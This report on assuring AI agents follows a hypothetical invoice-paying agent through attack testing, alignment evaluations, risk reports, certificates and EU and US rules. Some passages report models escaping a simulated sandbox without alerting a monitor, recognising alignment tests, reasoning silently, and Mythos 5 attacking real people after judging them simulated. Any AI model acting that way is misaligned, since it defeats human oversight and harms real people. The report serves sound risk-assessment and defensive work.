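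The rule is even less reliable against an attacker, because it assumes that cases are drawn at random and an attacker chooses them. Suppose the agent pays a false invoice only when the email contains a particular odd phrase, which appears in one honest email in a million. The agent could easily pass 300,000 random trials, but a fraudster who discovers the phrase can put it in every email. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the success rate rose from 11% with existing attacks to 81% with new ones, which shows how much the choice of attack can matter. A bound from random trials is therefore weak evidence about fraud, however many trials were run.

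### What an accuracy score leaves out

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes. In a separate filing, Princeton University researchers told NIST that accuracy alone doesn't adequately describe how an AI system behaves. Their study of 14 models measured four other properties:

- *Consistency*: whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness*: whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded requests.
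- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- *Safety*: how often it breaks set limits, and how much harm results.

Two agents can both handle 90% of invoices correctly but differ in how predictable their failures are. If one always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, the company can send those to a clerk. If the other fails on a different tenth of invoices each time, the company can't tell in advance which ones a clerk should handle.

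The team ran each task five times. That is enough to reveal an agent that approves a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, but five runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task. The method is therefore better for comparing models than for showing that failures are rare.

Princeton's researchers also recommend stricter thresholds where no person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect. A 90% success rate might be good enough for an agent that drafts payments for a person to check, but it would be far too low for one that sends them itself.

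### "The model will refuse"

A vendor might answer questions about fraud by saying that its model refuses harmful requests. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that commenters to NIST explicitly rejected such refusals as a control, because adaptive attacks often get past such defences.

Refusal is also a rate that depends on the request. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. If the refusal rate was the same there, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape.

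A company wouldn't see these rates, because customers use the model with its safeguards on. But the rates show that a model can refuse most of the time and still escape the sandbox often enough to matter. The purchasing agent's case is harder in one respect, because a false invoice looks like any other invoice, while a request to break out of a sandbox is easy to recognise.

### "The model is aligned"

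An aligned model is, roughly, one that reliably tries to do what its developer and users intend. Evidence for alignment comes mostly from tests that give a model a chance to misbehave. Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

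Models can also recognise a test. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If an evaluator ran 1,000 scenarios and saw no misconduct, the upper bound on the failure rate would appear to be 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 would show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 40 clean trials put the upper bound at about 7%.

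That calculation assumes the worst case, in which suspicion always makes the model behave better. Suspicion might make no difference. Anthropic encourages its models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. The 96% figure shows that the model often considered that it might be in a test, but not whether this changed its behaviour.

Anthropic's own audit gives some evidence that test awareness affects a model's choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, information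 that would let an evaluator correct for the effect.

Reading the model's written reasoning won't reliably reveal whether it suspects a test either. The same institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. 凤凰网科技 reports that the previous limit was about six minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down can presumably also suspect a test without mentioning it.

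A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In the July security exercise with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through their software supply chain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results.

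This undermines the common excuse that a model misbehaved in a test only because it recognised that the scenario was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count such behaviour as important evidence. The purchasing agent would be doing the same thing if it paid a strange invoice because it treated the invoice as a test.

### "The risk is low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as ai.rud.is notes. It supports this rating with a chain of eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal and that undetected severe misalignment is "very unlikely". These are qualitative judgements, and one rests partly on alignment tests. The report lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being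 tested may be more common than Anthropic believes.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought on balance that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because they judged that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

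That last doubt matters most because if Anthropic's methods would have produced a rating of "low" even when the risk was higher, the rating is little evidence of the actual risk. A conclusion based on limited capability also stops being valid as models improve, whereas one based on good safeguards might still hold.

Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. Still, a favourable review is less reliable when the company under review can veto it.

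METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. This time METR had extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

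None of this helps much in judging whether an agent can handle invoices safely. Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophic risks, and a model could deserve it while regularly paying fraudulent invoices. A vendor that quotes the rating to reassure a finance department is not addressing the risk of payment fraud.

### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a grading scheme that separates how good a safeguard is from how strong the evidence for it is. The scheme grades one released version of an agent in four steps.

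1. Fixed tools collect evidence about the release, such as its code and documentation.
2. Language models judge 40 capabilities, for example whether every run has a limit and whether the agent controls consequential actions. Each gets a rating from 0 to 3.
3. Each capability also gets an evidence grade, on a scale from documentation (E1) to independent testing (E5b).
4. Fixed rules turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 stripes. An agent can earn two stripes from documents and code alone. To earn a third, it must show its safety behaviours in actual runs.

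A statement in the purchasing agent's manual that it never pays an unregistered account would be only E1 evidence, even if the safeguard is excellent. A test in which outsiders tried to make it pay one would be much stronger evidence. A buyer would learn much more from a certificate that reported grades for both the safeguard and the evidence than from a pass.

Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents written in Python. They gave one stripe to 17 agents and two stripes to one. They couldn't place the other 12 because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed. Nobody ran the agents, so none could have earned more than two stripes. Naik and colleagues note that the low levels therefore don't show that the agents are bad.

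The scheme's judges assigned the same level in 27 of 30 cases when they saw the same evidence again, but in only 11 of 22 when they saw different evidence about the same agents. So the level depended heavily on which files the judges saw. The same could easily happen in a commercial audit, where the vendor usually supplies the files.

The scheme is research-grade. Its designers revised the rules after seeing their first results, haven't calibrated the thresholds and haven't yet shown that agents with more stripes cause less harm. They also surveyed 103 existing benchmarks and found a gap that a certification body could fill. They flagged only eight as dealing with authorisation, 11 with consequential actions and three with memory security.

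### NIST's proof

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that bears on any certificate for a fixed set of defences. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent, finite set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts from a later version of Gödel's result, in which for any checker there is some truth it can't establish.

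The guardrails on an AI system also form a finite set of rules. Vassilev counts cleaned training data, alignment training, and separate programs that check the model's output or limit its tools as guardrails. He proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. A developer can add a rule against a prompt that gets through, but the larger set is still finite, so another prompt will get through.

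The proof assumes that the guardrails stay fixed while the attacker searches and that the attacker can use anything human language can express. The result concerns robustness against all prompts, so a system could still resist nearly all of them. NIST points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. It also doesn't estimate how long the search would take.

The proof is a problem for guardrails that have to judge meaning, such as a filter for fraudulent messages or a rule to pay only what the company owes. It does not affect the payment service's check against the supplier register, because that check compares numbers and never interprets an email.

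Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. NIST presents the proof as support for this approach, but the support is indirect. The proof shows that fixed guardrails will fail somewhere but doesn't show that updating them works. Each updated set of guardrails is still finite, so some attack can still get past it. Vassilev argues that enough updating can make the next such attack cost more to find than attackers can afford. That is a sensible aim, but nobody has yet measured whether any company has achieved it for its agent.

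A certificate that depends on guardrails of this kind loses value over time, even if the vendor changes nothing, because attackers keep looking for ways around them. Yearly audits are frequent enough for a management system, but attack tests on an agent probably need to be run more often, with new attacks each time.

### Reading a vendor's certificates

Suppose the company buys a purchasing agent instead of running its own, and the vendor has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate. If all three cover the product being bought, the company may infer that the vendor controls access to its systems, that those controls worked during the audit period apart from any listed exceptions, that somebody is responsible for AI risks, and that outside testers attacked some version of the agent and found the results acceptable. This is much more assurance than most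 vendors provide, and it could save the company weeks of its own inquiries.

It may not infer a failure rate unless the vendor provides the numbers behind the pass. It should ask for these:

- which versions of the model, instructions and tools the testers used
- how many different cases they ran, how many failures they found and what they counted as a failure
- whether they wrote new attacks for this agent and had time to improve them
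- how many earlier versions had failed the same test
- what the vendor has changed since

A vendor that says only "we passed" gives the buyer no bound on the agent's failure rate. If the vendor instead reports that the current version paid none of 400 different fraudulent invoices, the buyer can put an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate for frauds of that kind.

Even the best answers describe the vendor's setup, not the company's. The company will connect its own contract store, set its own limits and deal with its own suppliers. A certified agent that can pay any account is more dangerous than an uncertified one that can pay only registered suppliers. So the company should run its own regression test of past invoices on the vendor's agent, and try to get a forbidden payment through its own gateway. The gateway test takes an afternoon and is the only one of these checks whose result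 doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

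## Risk management and legal duties

No test can show that an agent will never fail, so someone at the company must decide whether to accept the remaining risk. SP 800-53 assigns this decision to a senior official, who must authorise a system before it goes into operation (CA-6). The official relies on a risk assessment (RA-3), which estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. NIST's baselines include both controls at every impact level.

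The frameworks written for AI cover the same ground in more detail. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has four functions: setting policies and responsibilities (*govern*), establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect (*map*), testing and tracking the risks (*measure*), and deciding what to do about them (*manage*). ISO/IEC 42001 makes similar work a requirement for certification. ISO/IEC 23894, which is guidance only, adapts ISO's general risk management process to AI and lists typical sources of risk, such as a high level of automation.

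Four of their common requirements apply directly to agents.

| Requirement | SP 800-53 | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | On the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | CM-8 | Govern 1.6 | A.4.2 | The register lists the agent, its tools and its permissions |
| Named owner | CA-6 | Govern 2.1 | 5.3, A.3.2 | The finance director signs for the risk |
| Impact assessment | RA-3, RA-8 | Map 5.1 | 6.1.4, A.5 | The company considers harm to suppliers as well as to itself |
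| Review | RA-3, CA-6 | Govern 1.5 | 9.3 | The approval expires after six months |

The inventory is probably the hardest to get right, because employees can connect an agent to their mailbox in minutes without telling anyone. A risk assessment can't cover an agent that nobody has listed. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, cite a survey in which over 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools. They compared five frameworks, including the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, and concluded that none deals with such tools in enough practical detail for government bodies. The problem is real, but their ratings need checking because they credit the AI RMF with an "Explain" function that it doesn't have.

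### What needs a new reading

Risk assessments usually cover a system or an application. An agent should be assessed together with its tools and permissions, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, takes this view in a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Adding a payment tool to an existing agent should therefore trigger a new assessment, even if the model stays the same.

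The company also has to add harms from authorised actions to its list. RA-3 requires an assessment of the likelihood and magnitude of harm from *unauthorised* access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. An agent that pays disputed invoices with valid permissions may fall outside that wording, much as it falls outside the first part of the federal definition of an incident.

Estimating likelihood is the biggest difficulty with agents. A company can estimate how many laptops it will lose next year from how many it lost in previous years. The AI RMF likewise lists past uses of similar systems and public incident reports as bases for estimating likelihood. Agents have little such history, and a new model version makes part of it obsolete.

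Current research doesn't provide enough data to estimate how likely an AI agent is to cause a particular loss. Chu sorted attacks and defences into 28 combinations of system layer and timescale. Seven combinations had no published defence, although attacks had been documented in three of them. Koch and Wellbrock cite a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. That is a poor result, but a risk manager can't use it to calculate the probability of a fraudulent payment next month.

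A short period without serious incidents is also weak evidence of low risk. If the purchasing agent has run for four months without a serious incident, the calculation used for clean test trials gives an upper bound of 53% on the chance of one in any given month. The agent could therefore still have a serious incident every other month on average.

### A risk entry for the purchasing agent

The company can still write a useful risk entry, provided it keeps what it knows apart from what it is guessing.

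| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | The purchasing agent, with its model version, four tools, memory and credentials |
| Event | The agent, acting alone, pays money that the company doesn't owe |
| Possible causes | A false invoice, an injected instruction, a false note in memory or a misread request |
| Owner | Finance director |
| Impact without limits | Up to €2 million, the balance of the account |
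| Limits | Registered accounts only; €5,000 per payment; €10,000 per supplier in 30 days; €20,000 a day |
| Impact with limits | €10,000 in 30 days through one supplier; €100,000 in all if nobody notices for five working days |
| Likelihood | Between 0.5% and 50% a month |
| Basis for the likelihood | Four months of use, a regression test and judgement |
| Decision | Accept for six months; reassess earlier if the model, tools or permissions change |

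The impact figures are based on permissions, which an assessor can test at the gateway. The company doesn't know enough to give a single figure for likelihood, such as "2%", so it gives a range, though one so wide that it looks almost useless. The AI RMF allows for this in Measure 3.2, an outcome about tracking risks that current techniques can't measure well.

Losses from payments that the manager approves need a separate entry because different limits apply to them. The risk that the agent emails a confidential contract to an outsider also needs its own entry. A payment ceiling does not limit that harm, so the entry has to rely on limits on what the agent can read and whom it can email.

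### Why limiting impact is the better bet

The expected loss is the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. The table assumes that at most one incident occurs each month and that each incident costs the maximum.

| Arrangement | Largest loss | Expected monthly loss at 0.5% | Expected monthly loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | €2,000,000 | €10,000 | €1,000,000 |
| €20,000 a day, noticed after five days | €100,000 | €500 | €50,000 |
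| €20,000 a day, noticed the same evening | €20,000 | €100 | €10,000 |

In principle, making an incident 20 times less likely would reduce the expected loss as much as making it 20 times cheaper. The company can verify a payment ceiling, but a claim that a filter makes fraud 20 times less likely depends on which attacks the testers tried. The prompt injection defence Spotlighting, for example, looked strong until attackers adapted. The company could still lose €2 million if it relied on such a filter and the estimate was wrong.

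A ceiling may also make attacks less likely, since a fraudster has less to gain. Quick detection also limits impact, as the third row shows, so having a clerk review the day's payments every evening could help more than adding another filter.

Impact limits work less well when several agents fail together. If ten departments run agents on the same model, a faulty version could affect them all on the same day, and ten losses of €20,000 would total €200,000. The company should therefore add up the limits of all agents that share a model. Insurance might cover part of the total, but standard policies leave significant gaps for lawsuits over generative AI, according to a report cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The company should check what its own policy covers before relying on it.

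Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends much the same approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026). The voluntary framework has four parts: assess and bound the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help end users act responsibly. It separates factors that affect impact, such as whether an agent can change data or only read it and whether its actions are reversible, from factors that affect likelihood, such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. The first part is closest to the risk entry above, because the company sets the limits before the agent starts work. The last part is easy to overlook, but a manager who types "clear the backlog" needs to know how the agent might interpret that instruction.

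### When the EU AI Act applies

A company can choose to accept its own financial losses, but it can't waive legal duties that protect other people. The EU AI Act doesn't mention agents as a category, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The legal duties that apply depend on where the agent operates, what it does and whose rights it affects, not on how its developers built it.

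Articles 9, 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The purchasing agent normally isn't high-risk, although data protection law covers the personal details in suppliers' emails. If the company also used it to judge individual customers' creditworthiness, that use would be high-risk.

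| Article | What the provider must do | Why agents make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | An agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody foresaw |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | An agent may finish before anyone steps in, and training may teach it to avoid oversight |
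| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve suitable accuracy and resist errors and attacks | Prompt injection has no complete fix |

These duties fall mainly on the provider, which is whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is therefore a provider. A company that buys one has lighter duties as a deployer, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the agent and keeping its logs for at least six months. A company that bought an ordinary invoice agent and started using it to score loan applicants would take on the provider's duties.

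For Article 15, Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent's privileges should be enforced outside the generative model. The company's payment gateway already works this way.

They also conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The Act treats some changes after release as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of the system, so a provider that doesn't know what has changed can't tell whether it needs one. An agent that rewrites its own memory could easily have this problem. No court has tested this legal argument, but it gives providers another reason to record versions and the sources of an agent's notes.

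Providers now have until 2 December 2027 to meet the Act's high-risk duties for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to these dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

European standards bodies are writing standards for all three articles: prEN 18228 for risk management, prEN 18229-1 for oversight and prEN 18282 for cybersecurity. A provider that follows a finished standard accepted by the Commission is legally presumed to comply. In April, Nannini and colleagues described all three standards as working drafts that could still change, with completion planned for the end of 2026.

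The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements sold in the EU, overlaps with Article 15. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that is also such a product can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the Act's essential requirements. The Act has a separate standards programme, in which the standards body ETSI is developing 17 standards for products such as browsers, operating systems and firewalls. A vendor that sells a high-risk agent inside a browser might have to follow standards from both programmes. The company's own purchasing agent is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because the company doesn't sell it.

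### US banks and model risk

In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risk of faulty models. The new guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Agents would have fit poorly anyway, because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and the purchasing agent's main output is actions. If a bank ran such an agent, the guidance could still cover a conventional statistical model that scored its invoices for fraud.

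Banks still need to manage the risk despite the exclusion. Under a footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management practices should guide its controls on tools that the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance isn't enforceable, but KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) explains that supervisors can criticise a bank if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

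The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced the examiners' framework, mainly for generative and agentic AI. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank may use to classify an agent, including reversibility, autonomy, data sensitivity and the scope of its permissions. A bank may also document what an agent is not designed to do.

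The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. It also applies only to the OCC's examiners. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and doesn't require banks to add up their AI risks. This saves banks from running a second risk process. But a bank that records one agent under operational risk and another under credit risk could easily miss that both depend on the same model, so it should keep a combined list even though nobody requires one.

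### Low-risk tasks only, or graduated autonomy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend *graduated autonomy*, in which an organisation gives an agent little access at first, expands it as evaluations justify, and reduces it after failures. The two recommendations are in tension, because restricting an agent to low-risk tasks limits how far its access can expand.

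The cautious advice is well founded, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of failure well and an organisation that limits its agents to drafting and searching avoids the worst outcomes even if its other controls fail. The agencies also recommend considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process.

However, a blanket restriction on agents gives up benefits. The OCC expects that well-controlled agents can improve fraud detection and lower costs. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks also produces little operational evidence about the controls that riskier tasks need. People make mistakes too, so the fair comparison for an agent that pays invoices is the clerk who pays them now.

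For the purchasing agent, graduated autonomy could have three stages, with a clerk checking the payments each evening.

| Stage | What the agent may do alone | Largest loss before the evening check | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments for a person to release | None | Staff rarely have to correct a draft |
| 2 | Pay up to €500, and €2,000 a day | €2,000 | New attacks by outside testers fail to get past the gateway |
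| 3 | Pay up to €5,000, and €20,000 a day | €20,000 | None; the manager approves anything larger |

This plan's weak point is the assumption that success at one stage shows the agent is ready for the next. A thousand correct payments of under €500 are decent evidence that the agent handles ordinary invoices properly, but poor evidence that it can resist fraud. A criminal has little reason to attack an agent that can pay only €500 and may wait until the limit rises. However good the record at stage 2, the company should therefore move to stage 3 only if it could afford to lose €20,000 in a day. It should also return to an earlier stage when the model changes, when the agent tries to get around a control, or when nobody can explain a payment.

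On this view, the disagreement is partly about whether "low-risk" describes a task alone or the task with limits on the agent. Organisations can make some tasks low-risk by limiting what the agent can do. For example, letting an agent pay registered suppliers up to €500, with a daily ceiling and an evening check, may be less risky than letting it draft and send email to anyone.

This doesn't work for every task. An agent that rejects job applicants harms people outside the company, and a spending limit doesn't protect them. The purchasing agent also reads confidential contracts, so even stage 1 departs from the agencies' advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks. If the finance director accepts that, the risk entry should record the departure and the reason for it.
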